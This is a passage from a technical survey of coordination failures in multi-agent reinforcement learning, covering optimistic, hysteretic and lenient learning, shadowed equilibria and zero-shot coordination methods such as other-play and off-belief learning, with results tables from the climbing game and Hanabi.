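The estimate stays at 11. After the agents have tried every combination, agent 1's estimates for a, b and c are 11, 7 and 5, and it chooses a. The initial estimates have to be low for this to work, because an agent that started with an estimate of 50 for every action would never receive a reward high enough to change them.

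Hysteretic learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, pays some attention to bad results. It uses the normal learning rate α when a reward is at least as high as the estimate, and a smaller rate β when the reward is lower:

*Q*(a) ← *Q*(a) + α(*r* − *Q*(a)) if *r* ≥ *Q*(a)

*Q*(a) ← *Q*(a) + β(*r* − *Q*(a)) if *r* < *Q*(a)

With β at 0.01, the −30 lowers the estimate from 11 to 10.59. The ratio of β to α determines how optimistic the agent is. If β is a tenth of α and the partner keeps choosing at random, agent 1's estimates settle around 6.7 for a, 4.8 for b and 4.2 for c, so it prefers a. Once β is more than a fifth of α, it prefers c instead.

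Lenient learning starts out optimistic and becomes less so with experience. In Wei and Luke's version, each action has a temperature *T* that starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% each time the agent chooses it. The agent always learns from a reward that equals or exceeds its estimate. It learns from a lower one with probability

1 − *e*^(−1/(θ*T*))

where θ sets how long the leniency lasts. With θ at 1, an agent accepts about 2% of bad results at first. After it has chosen the action some 640 times, *T* has fallen to 2 and it accepts 39%. Eventually it accepts nearly all of them and behaves like an ordinary learner. By then, if all has gone well, its partner has stopped experimenting and the average reward for a is close to 11.

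Claus and Boutilier tried a related approach with joint-action learners, which can look up the best cell for each action directly. Using only the best cell worked badly in the penalty game because the agents could not tell which of the two good equilibria to aim for. When the agents weighted each best cell by the probability that the partner would match it, they reached an optimal equilibrium every time.

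### How the rules compare

Matignon and colleagues ran 500 trials of several methods on each of three versions of the climbing game. Wei and Luke later ran 10,000 trials with their own settings. The table shows the percentage of trials that ended at the best joint action. A dash means the study did not test that method.

| Learning rule | Fixed rewards: Matignon / Wei and Luke | One noisy cell: Matignon / Wei and Luke | All cells noisy: Matignon / Wei and Luke |
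|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16 / 17 | – / 18 | – / 18 |
| Optimistic | 100 / 100 | 7 / 28 | – / 39 |
| Hysteretic | 100 / 100 | 82 / 75 | 0 / 26 |
| Lenient | – / 100 | – / 99 | – / 90 |

With fixed rewards, the results agree closely. Ordinary learners reach the best joint action in about one trial in six, while optimistic and hysteretic learners always reach it. Both teams tuned the settings for each method and game, so these figures are favourable. Tuning can make a large difference. In the penalty game with *k* at −100, Matignon and colleagues' ordinary learners succeeded in 97% of trials when the temperature fell by 0.3% per round, and in none when it fell by 10%.

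Random rewards can mislead optimistic learners. In the version with one noisy cell, (b, b) pays 14 or 0 with equal probability, so its average is still 7, but an optimistic learner judges b by the 14 and ranks it above a. It cannot distinguish a reward that was high by luck from one that was high because its partner chose the right action. Lenient learners do better because they eventually start averaging rewards. Another method, recursive FMQ, tracks how often each action brings its best reward and gives that reward more weight the more often it occurs. It succeeded in every trial with one noisy cell and in 58% of trials when all cells were noisy.

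Relative overgeneralization can also arise from what a choice leads to later. In one of Wei and Luke's games, the agents' first moves bring no immediate reward but determine which second stage they play. If both choose a, they can earn 5 in the next stage. If only one does, they earn nothing, and if neither does, they reach a stage worth 3 or 4. Ordinary learners found the best strategy in 34% of trials, compared with 100% for lenient learners.

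### Larger tasks and neural networks

Neural networks do not remove the problem. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (Wei, Wicke and colleagues, 2018) shows mathematically that policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards actions that have brought high rewards, base the size of each adjustment on an action's value averaged over what the other agents do. MADDPG, a well-known method of this type, trains a shared network to estimate the value of joint actions, but it takes the partners' actions from a store of past experience, so in effect it also averages over them.

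The test came from earlier work on coevolution. Two agents each choose a number, and the payoffs form a landscape with a broad hill whose peak is worth 0 and a narrow hill whose peak is worth 10. The slope leads up the broad hill from almost everywhere. MADDPG never reached the better peak in 50 runs. Multiagent soft Q-learning, which searches widely over joint actions before committing to one, reached it in 72% of runs.

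That success depended on the width of the narrow hill. *Negotiated Reasoning* (Sheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) varied this width in a version with three agents. Soft Q-learning scored 8.92 out of 10 when the width setting was 3, but −0.58 when it was 2. A lenient method with neural networks fell from 9.54 to 1.63. The paper's own method stayed above 9.5, but it trains the agents together and has them share random numbers when they act, so it offers little help to developers who work separately.

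Sheng and colleagues distinguish failures in training, when an agent has a wrong model of its partners, from failures in execution, when the team would do better if an agent knew what the others were about to do. In their example of an execution failure, the agents mix up two equally good joint actions. That is miscoordination in the terms used here, so their results for "relative over-generalization" partly concern a different problem.

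*CURO* (Shi, Liu and Peng, 2022) tested larger games. In one, eight predators chase eight prey on a grid. The team gains 10 when two neighbouring predators try to catch the same prey at once, and loses 2 when one tries alone. If two predators are next to the prey, the chance that one will try has to be only above one in seven for the other to get a better expected immediate reward by trying too. But during early exploration, a partner is seldom both next to the same prey and trying to catch it. QMIX, a widely used method, never learned to score above zero. When a catch required three predators on a larger grid, two other, more advanced methods also failed.

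The penalty appears to be responsible. QMIX wins almost all the standard battles in a benchmark based on the video game *StarCraft II*, where the usual rewards do not punish a team for its own losses. When Shi and colleagues added such a punishment, QMIX learned nothing useful on any of the four maps they tried. They then trained the agents without the penalty first and introduced it later, keeping the earlier experience in memory, and win rates were at or near 100% on all four maps. This method works only if the designer can identify the penalty and switch it off.

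Zhu and colleagues tested MaxMax Q-learning, an extension of optimism. Each agent estimates the range of situations that might follow its action, samples 15 of them and learns from the most valuable, assuming that good partners would bring it about. In one task, two agents must enter a target area together, and they receive a penalty if one enters alone.

| Average total reward (higher is better) | Penalty 0.2 | Penalty 0.5 |
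|---|---|---|
| MaxMax Q-learning | −15.7 | −18.0 |
| Hysteretic learning | −19.1 | −50.1 |
| Ordinary independent learning | −30.9 | −60.3 |

Hysteretic learning did almost as well as MaxMax Q-learning when the penalty was small, but far worse when it was larger. The averages cover only eight training runs per method, and some methods varied widely between runs. Still, MaxMax Q-learning also had the best average when the agents chased moving prey and when they jointly controlled a simulated running robot.

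More recent work still treats the problem as open. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that adapt too cautiously to noisy or misaligned partners, and criticises existing optimistic methods for relying on ad hoc adjustments without a mathematical theory of why they work. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that trained agents tend to take a non-cooperative option when one is available. Relative overgeneralization would produce this behaviour, but agents might also work alone because it is easier to learn.

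### What optimism assumes about the partner

All these remedies rest on the assumption that a bad result is temporary. When an agent plays action a and gets −30, the assumption is that its partner was experimenting or has not yet learned its part, and will eventually play it. Wei and Luke justify leniency on the grounds that early in training no agent has yet learned to act well. If both agents learn by an optimistic rule, the assumption is partly self-fulfilling, because each keeps playing action a long enough for the other to discover its value.

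An optimistic rule keeps two learners from settling on the safe action, but it does badly against a partner that has finished learning, because that partner will not adapt. Suppose agent 2 in the climbing game permanently plays a 10% of the time and b and c 45% each. Agent 1 occasionally receives 11 when it tries a, so an optimistic rule ranks a first and keeps choosing it. Agent 1 then receives the −30 penalty 45% of the time, and its average payoff is 0.1 × 11 − 0.45 × 30 = −12.4. An ordinary learner would find that b averages 2.85 and choose that, which is correct because an agent with a fixed partner should maximise its average payoff.

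## Shadowed equilibria and the failures of learning at the same time

In the climbing game, action a has a poor average and also risks a penalty of −30. The same cell causes both, but a payoff table can have one feature without the other. Matignon and colleagues define a failure that depends only on the penalty. A joint action shadows an equilibrium if one agent, by departing alone from the equilibrium, can cause a worse result than any agent could cause by departing alone from the other joint action. In symbols, π̂ shadows the equilibrium π if

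min *U*(σᵢ, π₋ᵢ) < min *U*(σⱼ, π̂₋ⱼ)

As before, *U* is the expected long-term payoff. On the left, agent *i* follows some policy σᵢ while the others follow π. On the right, agent *j* does the same while the others follow π̂. Each minimum is taken over every agent and every policy that agent could follow, including its original one.

For the climbing game, the check looks like this:

| Joint action | Payoff | If agent 1 alone switches | If agent 2 alone switches | Worst result |
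|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, a) | 11 | −30 or 0 | −30 or 0 | −30 |
| (b, b) | 7 | −30 or 0 | −30 or 6 | −30 |
| (c, c) | 5 | 0 or 6 | 0 or 0 | 0 |

Since −30 is less than 0, (c, c) shadows both equilibria, but it is not an equilibrium itself, as the previous section showed. Matignon and colleagues call such a joint action "potentially tempting" for independent learners. The agents may pass through it and settle elsewhere, as they did in Claus and Boutilier's run.

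### Worst cases and averages

Relative overgeneralization depends on average payoffs, while shadowing depends on the worst payoff that can result when one agent changes its action alone. Wei and Luke's game, with rows 10, 0, 0; 0, 5, 6; and 0, 6, 7, has relative overgeneralization but no shadowing. Action c has the highest average payoff, so it draws learners away from (a, a). Every row and column contains a 0, the lowest payoff in the game, so from any joint action, one agent acting alone can bring the payoff down to 0. Since this worst payoff is the same for every joint action, none shadows another.

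The next game has the second problem without the first. Action a could be a compact data format, b an outdated format that damages a few records when paired with the compact one, and c plain text.

| | Codex: a | Codex: b | Codex: c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude: a** | 10 | −1 | 4 | 4.33 |
| **Claude: b** | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| **Claude: c** | 4 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Both (a, a) and (c, c) are equilibria. If one agent departs alone, the payoff can fall to −1 from (a, a) but only to 0 from (c, c), so (c, c) shadows (a, a). Action a still has the highest average payoff. It beats c whenever the partner plays a more than one time in seven, and a partner choosing at random plays a one time in three. Ordinary learners that start by exploring at random would therefore lean towards the best joint action.

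The two conditions also differ in the penalty game from earlier. The mediocre equilibrium (b, b) shadows (a, a) whenever *k* is negative, but b has the best average only when *k* is below −8. At *k* = −5, for example, (a, a) is shadowed even though a averages 1.67 and b averages 0.67.

In a symmetric game like the one in the table, (c, c) shadows (a, a) exactly when the lowest payoff in row c is higher than the lowest in row a. An agent that judged each action by its worst result would then prefer c to a, even if a had the better average. Because shadowing depends on how bad the result of a single departure can be, it is also relevant to whether agents can keep a good joint action once they have found it.

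### When two actions are enough

Suppose that two agents have two actions each and no two payoffs are equal. If there are two equilibria, they must be at opposite corners of the table, say (a, a) and (b, b), because one of any two neighbouring cells has a higher payoff, and a single agent can switch to it. If one agent switches away from either equilibrium, the result is (a, b) or (b, a). The worst result of such a switch is therefore the same for both equilibria, so neither shadows the other.

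The definition also allows an equilibrium to be shadowed by a joint action that is not itself an equilibrium. This makes no difference in a symmetric game, but it can in an asymmetric one, such as the game with payoff rows 10, 5 and 0, 6. If agent 1 leaves (a, a), the payoff falls to 0, whereas the lowest payoff at or next to (a, b) is 5, so (a, b) formally shadows (a, a). This does little harm, because agent 2 can move from (a, b) to (a, a) and raise the payoff from 5 to 10.

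With three agents, two actions are enough for a serious problem. Suppose three coding agents each choose a new or an old format:

| Agents that choose the new format | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff to all** | 5 | 0 | −10 | 10 |

Both unanimous choices are equilibria. If one agent departs from "all new", the result is −10, and if one departs from "all old", it is 0, so "all old" shadows "all new". If the other two agents choose at random, the new format averages −2.5 and the old one −1.25, so relative overgeneralization occurs as well. Because this happens with three agents and only two actions each, Wei and Luke's minimum of three actions applies only to games with two agents.

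A sequence of choices can have the same effect. Matignon and colleagues tested learning agents on a game devised by Boutilier, in which agent 1 first picks either a safe route with a reward of 7 or a risky one. On the risky route, the agents get the best reward if they then choose the same one of two actions, and a reward of *k* if they don't. Ordinary independent learners found the best route in all 200 trials when *k* was 0, but when *k* was −100 they found it in 6% of trials and took the safe route in the rest.

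### Other meanings of "shadowing"

Fulda and Ventura used the term "action shadowing" five years before Matignon and colleagues published their definition. In their usage, an individual action shadows a joint action when it looks best to an agent, given how its partners behave, but every joint action that includes it is worse than the shadowed one. The shadowing is "maximal" if the joint action that the agent misses has the highest possible payoff. In Wei and Luke's game with a random partner, c looks best but can never yield more than 7, so it maximally shadows (a, a). In the game with the outdated format, a looks best and is part of (a, a), so there is no action shadowing. The two definitions sort the tables in opposite ways:

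| | Wei and Luke's game | Game with the outdated format |
|---|---|---|
| Relative overgeneralization | Yes | No |
| Fulda and Ventura's maximal action shadowing, random partner | Yes | No |
| Matignon and colleagues' shadowed equilibrium | No | Yes |

Matignon and colleagues credit Fulda and Ventura with introducing the term "shadowed equilibrium" for the choice between equally good equilibria, but Fulda and Ventura's paper treats action shadowing and equilibrium selection as separate problems. Matignon and colleagues consider their own definition closer to Panait, Tuyls and Luke's *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners* (2008).

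Later papers often merge the ideas. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2018), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, repeat Matignon and colleagues' formula but describe relative overgeneralization as the result of a shadowed equilibrium, and the survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does the same. Wei and Luke's table is a counterexample to that description. *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses "shadowed equilibria" for poor equilibria that agents can leave only by all switching at once, which would include the slow but matching lists in the introduction. *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) uses it for a case where many distracting actions lower the best action's average. A paper that reports progress on shadowed equilibria may therefore have tested any of several problems.

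### A partner that changes while the agent learns

The failures so far depend on payoffs. Others arise only because the agents learn at the same time.

Suppose Claude and Codex each keep the same format after a success and switch after a failure. Claude begins with a list and Codex with a dictionary. The page breaks, so both switch, and now Claude uses a dictionary and Codex a list. They will keep switching and never match. If only one of them switched after a failure and the other kept its format, they would match on the second attempt.

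Researchers call this the moving-target problem, or non-stationarity. An environment is stationary if the same action in the same situation always has the same probability of leading to each result. Proofs that methods such as Q-learning will find the best policy generally assume a stationary environment. But returning a list is worth 8 to Claude when Codex uses lists 80% of the time, and only 3 if Codex's training lowers that figure to 30%. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can change in this way even when its own policy does not.

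Garrido-Merchán (2026) states in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that an agent may treat its partners as part of the environment if they are stationary, but not if they are learning. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), the problem is milder when an agent's reward depends less on what others do. This helps little in common-interest games, because one agent's mistake changes everyone's reward.

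Many neural-network agents have a further difficulty because they learn repeatedly from a replay memory, a store of past experiences. If the memory holds the last 10,000 rounds and the partner changed its convention 1,000 rounds ago, nine-tenths of the stored examples show the partner's old convention.

Losing the guarantee does not mean that learning will fail, as the emergent coordination in the earlier matching games showed.

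### Noise from exploration

A learner has to try actions that currently look worse, or it may never discover a better one. To its partners, these trials look like mistakes or changes of policy. If *n* agents each explore with probability *e*, independently of one another, the probability that at least one of them explores is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

Matignon and colleagues call this the global exploration. In their trials of Boutilier's game, two agents each explored 5% of the time, so at least one did so in 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of steps. The figure rises quickly with more agents:

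| Number of agents | Chance that at least one explores, if each does so 5% of the time | Individual rate that keeps this chance at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.75% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 0.5% |

An agent's exploration matters only if that agent affects the result. Matignon and colleagues also simulated a surface of 270 small actuators that push an object towards a goal, each exploring 0.05% of the time. At least one of the 270 explored in about 13% of steps. But no more than 16 could act on the object at once, and the chance that at least one of 16 explores in a given step is 0.8%.

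A single exploratory action can undo a good joint policy. Suppose both agents in the climbing game have settled on action a, which each values at 11. They still value c at 1.67 for agent 1 and 3.67 for agent 2, estimates they formed while their partner chose at random. Their learning rate is 0.5.

1. Agent 2 tries b. The payoff is −30, and agent 1's estimate for a falls from 11 to −9.5.
2. Agent 1 switches to c. Agent 2 has gone back to a, but the payoff is now 0, so its own estimate for a falls to 5.5.
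3. The same thing happens again, and agent 2's estimate for a falls to 2.75.
4. Agent 2 now prefers c as well. The agents receive 5, and their estimates for c rise.

Agent 2 had not abandoned a, but agent 1 reacted as if it had. Matignon and colleagues call this vicious circle the alter-exploration problem. The severe penalty makes it worse, and this is how shadowing affects agents that have already found the best joint action. With the learning rate of 0.1 from the earlier example, agent 1's estimate would have stayed high enough for it to keep playing a. Matignon and colleagues recommend that rate when global exploration is about 10%, although slower learning takes more rounds.

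Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) study a similar loss of cooperation in *The Price of Paranoia*, using a stag hunt where each hunter has its own payoff. They argue that a more cautious objective makes the loss worse, because only hunting stag has a variable payoff. In the earlier stag hunt, a hunter needed to be 70% sure that its partner would hunt stag before doing so itself. If it subtracted half the standard deviation of its payoff from the average, it would need to be about 87% sure. Ganguly and colleagues propose leaving the payoffs unchanged and making smaller updates when the partner is hard to predict.

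Whether noise favours the safe choice or the best one depends on the game. Garrido-Merchán analyses log-linear learning, in which agents revise their actions one at a time, usually choosing the action with the highest payoff given what the others are doing, but sometimes making an error. In a stag hunt whose equilibria have payoffs of 4 and 3, this process ends up at the safe one, worth 3, with probability 0.99995 when errors are rare. In games of this kind, the process favours the joint action that maximises a function called the potential. In a common-interest game, the shared payoff is itself a potential, so the same process would eventually favour the best joint action. But this may take a very long time, and each agent must know the payoff of each of its actions against its partner's current one, which independent learners do not.

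### Mistaking a partner's exploration for bad luck

Games can also have random rewards, and an independent learner cannot easily tell this randomness from its partner's exploration. Suppose agent 1 in the climbing game plays a ten times, receiving 11 nine times and −30 once, for an average of 6.9. If the −30 came from its partner trying b, (a, a) is still worth 11 and agent 1 should stay with it. If instead the partner played a every time and (a, a) itself pays −30 one time in ten, (a, a) is worth only 6.9, and the agents would do slightly better at (b, b), which pays 7. Agent 1's records are identical in both cases, but an agent that saw its partner's actions could tell them apart.

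An independent learner can get some evidence about the cause of bad results by waiting. If the bad results become rarer as its partner explores less, the partner probably caused them. The optimistic and lenient rules in the previous section make different assumptions about that cause.

The problem grows with the number of agents. Matignon and colleagues extended the penalty game to up to five agents. With fixed rewards, ordinary independent learners found an optimal joint action in at least 97% of trials at every group size. When the reward for the mediocre option was random, they succeeded in 98% of trials with three agents, but only 6% with four and 10% with five. The settings differed between group sizes, so the number of agents may not explain the whole drop. Recursive FMQ, described earlier, still succeeded in more than 90% of trials.

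Palmer and colleagues built a larger version of the climbing game in which two simulated firefighters each make an irreversible choice. Hysteretic and lenient learners mostly reached the better joint policies when they could see each other choose, but settled on worse ones when they could not. Staying lenient let lucky rewards mislead the lenient learners, but averaging rewards exposed them to relative overgeneralization. A method that discarded episodes with unusually low or high total rewards consistently reached the best joint policy, whether or not the firefighters could see each other choose.

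### Which failures belong to the game

One way to sort these failures is to ask what would happen if the partner stopped learning and exploring, and always responded to the same situation in the same way.

| Problem | Source | With a fixed partner |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Payoffs | Remains until the agent finds out which convention the partner uses |
| Shadowed equilibrium | Payoffs | Remains, so a wrong guess is still costly |
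| Relative overgeneralization | Payoffs, combined with varied behaviour by the partner | Remains only while the agent is unsure what the partner will do |
| Random rewards | The game | Remain, but the agent can safely average them |
| Moving target | Simultaneous learning | Disappears |
| Exploration noise | Simultaneous learning | Disappears |

Relative overgeneralization belongs partly to both groups. The payoffs determine which action does best against a mixture of partner actions, but they don't produce the mixture. For independent Q-learners, Zhu and colleagues attribute it to experience gathered while the partners' policies are changing and include random exploration. When an agent meets an unfamiliar partner that has finished training, the agent's own uncertainty can have the same effect. If it thinks that a, b and c are equally likely, it will calculate the same averages as a learner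 whose partner chooses among them at random.

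## Zero-shot coordination, or training apart to meet once

Agents that learn together can settle on a convention by trial and error. In zero-shot coordination, agents meet without having practiced together, so anything that helps them coordinate has to come from how their designers trained them.

Hu and colleagues let designers agree on a learning rule, but not on strategies or on the random seed, a number that determines the chance events in a training run. Each designer uses the rule to train a whole team and keeps only one member. The kept agents then play together once.

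They may not rely on names either. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this condition as a game. Each designer receives the same task with its states, actions and observations renamed at random, so one designer's "lever 3" may be another's "lever 7". This rules out most of Schelling's focal points, because a rule such as "take the first in the alphabet" would pick different options for different designers. Claude and Codex are better off in this respect, since both can read the words "list" and "dictionary".

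Researchers usually test a rule by running the same training program with several seeds and pairing the results. With *n* runs that produce the joint policies π₁ to πₙ, and XP for the cross-play score defined earlier,

average self-play = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *J*(πᵢ)

average cross-play = 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ XP(πᵢ, πⱼ)

The self-play–cross-play gap is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score. Suppose six runs learn the first table in the introduction, and three settle on lists and three on dictionaries. The average self-play score is 10. Each agent matches agents from only two of the five other runs, so the average cross-play score is 4 and the gap is 6.

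### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They get 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. As with the ten equally good formats earlier, they can only guess, so they score 0.1 on average.

Now suppose one of the levers gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1. The other nine are still indistinguishable, but both strangers can find this one because it is unique.

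| Plan | Score with a copy of itself | Average score with a separately trained agent that has the same plan |
|---|---|---|
| Settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1 | 1 | 1/9, or about 0.11 |
| Pull the lever that pays 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The worse lever would remain the right choice at any payoff above 1/9. Ordinary self-play never selects it, because two agents that train together can always do better by agreeing on one of the others. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, self-play agents earned 1 point with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

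The agents again pass up the highest payoff, this time because nine joint actions tie for best and strangers have no way to choose the same one. This differs from relative overgeneralization in the climbing game, where the best joint action was unique and two well-informed strangers could have found it.

### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, uses the symmetries of a game. A symmetry is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the game's rewards and consequences unchanged. Swapping two levers that each give a reward of 1 is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not, because the rewards change.

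Self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest payoff *J*(π¹, π²), where π¹ and π² are the two agents' parts. Other-play maximises

*J*_OP(π) = average over all symmetries φ of *J*(π¹, φ(π²))

Here φ(π²) is the partner's policy after relabelling. In practice, training goes like this:

1. At the start of each practice game, the program draws a random symmetry for each agent.
2. Each agent sees the game, and acts in it, through its own relabelling.
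3. The agents learn from the shared reward in the ordinary way.

Two agents that both choose "lever 3" now pull different levers in eight games out of nine. Relabelling never moves the 0.9 lever, so the agents learn to pull that one.

Hu and colleagues argued that if every designer uses other-play, none can gain by switching to another rule, and that no other arrangement with this property gives a higher reward. Treutlein and colleagues found a flaw in the argument. In their example, two agents each pull one of two levers in each of two rounds. They score 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each agent sees which lever the other pulled.

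In the first round the agents can only guess. If they match, they can match again in the second round by both repeating their lever or both switching to the other one. Either plan earns 0.5 on average, the most that other-play allows. But when an agent that repeats meets one that switches, every match in round one leads to a mismatch in round two, and the average falls to −0.5. Both plans score equally under other-play, and in Treutlein and colleagues' experiments different training runs learned different ones.

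A third lever would solve the problem. After a match, the two unused levers are indistinguishable, so repeating their choice is the only plan both agents can identify. After a mismatch, only one lever is unused, and both can move to it.

Treutlein and colleagues also repaired other-play by having each designer train several policies and pick the one that scores highest on a shared function. In their experiments, this function was a neural network with random weights generated from an agreed seed. They proved that this method is optimal for the problem as stated, but concluded that the problem needs restating because an agreed seed is itself an arbitrary convention. In their revised version, designers may share high-level ideas for a learning method but not seeds, parameters or code. They acknowledged that this boundary is vague. For example, a general preference for simple strategies, which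 would favour repeating over switching, might count as a high-level idea, and so might a written principle for coordinating.

### Hanabi and the scores of 2020

Most of the evidence comes from the card game Hanabi. Its 50 cards come in five colours, each with three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. Players work together to build a stack in each colour from 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards that only the other player can see.

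On each turn, a player plays a card, discards a card, or uses one of eight hint tokens to name a colour or rank and point out every card in the partner's hand that has it. A played card succeeds if it is the next one in its colour's stack. Otherwise, the team loses one of its three lives. Discarding a card or completing a stack restores a token. The score is the number of cards successfully played, up to 25, or zero if the team loses all its lives.

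Hints are scarce, so good players use them to convey more than their literal content, and agents that train together invent codes to do this. One self-play agent that Hu and colleagues examined hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

The five colours are interchangeable, which gives 5! = 120 symmetries, but the ranks are not, because cards must be played in rank order. Hu and colleagues added other-play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then a leading self-play method. They did this with and without an extra training task in which agents predict whether a card is playable, and trained 12 agents of each kind, using four network designs.

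| Method (2020) | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good in self-play. The prediction task has nothing to do with symmetry, but it helped slightly more than other-play, apparently because it encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards. Other-play also still allows some secret codes. Shuffling the colours stops "blue" from having a private meaning, but two agents can still agree that a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card". Treutlein and colleagues suspect that ties like the one in their lever game account for part of the gap of more than 8 points that remains when SAD uses other-play alone.

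Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with each of two bots. They averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play bot and 9.15 with a self-play bot, counting cards played even in games where the team ran out of lives. That self-play bot had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so its score with those agents was a poor guide to how well it would play with people.

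### Off-belief learning

A different approach addresses the codes themselves. A secret code works because each agent draws conclusions from the other's choices, such as "it hinted blue, so it must want me to play the first card". *Off-Belief Learning* removes these conclusions, then puts them back in a controlled way.

The method starts from a fixed policy π₀, usually one that acts at random, and trains a new policy π₁. When an agent interprets the past, it assumes that everybody has been following π₀. When it plans ahead, it assumes that everybody will follow π₁. The value of a situation in which agent *i* has seen the history τⁱ is

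*V*(τⁱ) = average of *V*^π₁(τ), with τ drawn from the full histories that are likely given τⁱ if everybody had followed π₀

where *V*^π₁(τ) is the expected payoff if everyone follows π₁ from there on.

A toy game from the same paper shows the effect. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can guess, winning 10 points if right and losing 10 if wrong, or end the game for 0.5 points.

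| Alice's choice | What Bob concludes if he assumes she acted at random | Bob's best reply | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the light | Cat and dog are equally likely | Ends the game | 0.5 |
| Ends the game | – | – | 1 |
| Removes the barrier | He can see the pet | Guesses correctly | 10 − 5 = 5 |

Alice therefore removes the barrier. Self-play agents learn to use the light instead, which carries no penalty. But "on" comes to mean a cat in some runs and a dog in others, so agents paired from different runs score 10 about half the time and −10 otherwise, averaging near zero. Training Alice to respond to a random partner also fails. That partner would guess at random even if it could see the pet, so removing the barrier would bring a penalty and no benefit, and Alice would end the game.

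*Off-Belief Learning* proves that for a given π₀ the method leads to one policy, whatever the seed. The reason is that π₀ settles how each agent reads the past. The agent that moves last then has definite beliefs and a definite best choice, which settles the choice of the agent before it, and so on back to the start. (The method chooses between near-equal actions with the same exponential formula as Boltzmann exploration, which takes care of ties.)

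A second round of training can use π₁ as the new assumption about the past. Agents at this second level infer, for example, that a partner who passed up a useful move had a reason. Scores in two-player Hanabi rise with each level:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With a bot trained on human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play, same network | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
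| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level 1 result shows that two players can score almost 21 points out of 25 without any conventions.

The proof covers only games in which agents take turns. In a single simultaneous choice between two equally good formats, there are no earlier moves to interpret, so off-belief learning reduces to self-play and can settle on either format. A designer can put the moves in an artificial order, but the result may then depend on that order. The method also cannot use messages that have no direct effect on the score, because it interprets them as if they were sent at random, and random messages carry no information. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) reports that the method does poorly in a hint-and-guess game for this reason. Existing methods that let agents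 invent a message code during training do badly when the listener is new, as Lo, Foerster and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*.

### Expected return symmetries

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and even a complete list can leave agents with incompatible conventions. In Hanabi, other-play agents consistently learn to use rank hints to tell a partner to play a card. A team could do nearly as well with colour hints, but swapping the colours around doesn't turn one convention into the other. In the tests in *Off-Belief Learning*, other-play agents scored 4.05 with a bot that favoured colour hints.

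*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) widens the definition of a symmetry to include any relabelling that turns every optimal policy into another optimal policy, even if the game would run differently under the new names. In one of the paper's small games, two ways of matching lead through different states to the same total reward. Other-play would miss this symmetry because swapping the two changes the game, even though the achievable payoff stays the same.

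A designer can learn such symmetries without knowing any in advance. In the Hanabi experiments, each agent's training began with six ordinary self-play policies. The program then chose two actions to swap and trained a network to relabel the observations so that the six policies still scored well under the new labels. It repeated this for 64 swaps, kept the 11 relabellings that did best, and ran other-play with them.

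Muglich and colleagues compared this with independent PPO, a standard method in which each agent learns by gradually adjusting its own policy. The cross-play score was 4.02 for independent PPO alone, 8.61 with other-play and all 120 colour symmetries, and 21.64 with the 11 learned symmetries. Self-play scores stayed close to 24 throughout.

The method worked less well in Overcooked V2, a kitchen game. Average cross-play scores rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play scores fell from 162 to 28. The gap between them shrank mainly because the agents became much worse at working with their own partners. The method also fails in the two-round game with two levers, since no relabelling turns "repeat" into "switch".

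### More randomness during training

The best Hanabi scores now come from a much simpler method. Many training methods give agents a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices, to keep them exploring. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) raised this bonus well above its usual level and, after training, had each agent always take the action its policy gave the highest probability.

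They explain the idea with this game:

| | a | b | c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2 | −2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| **b** | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| **c** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

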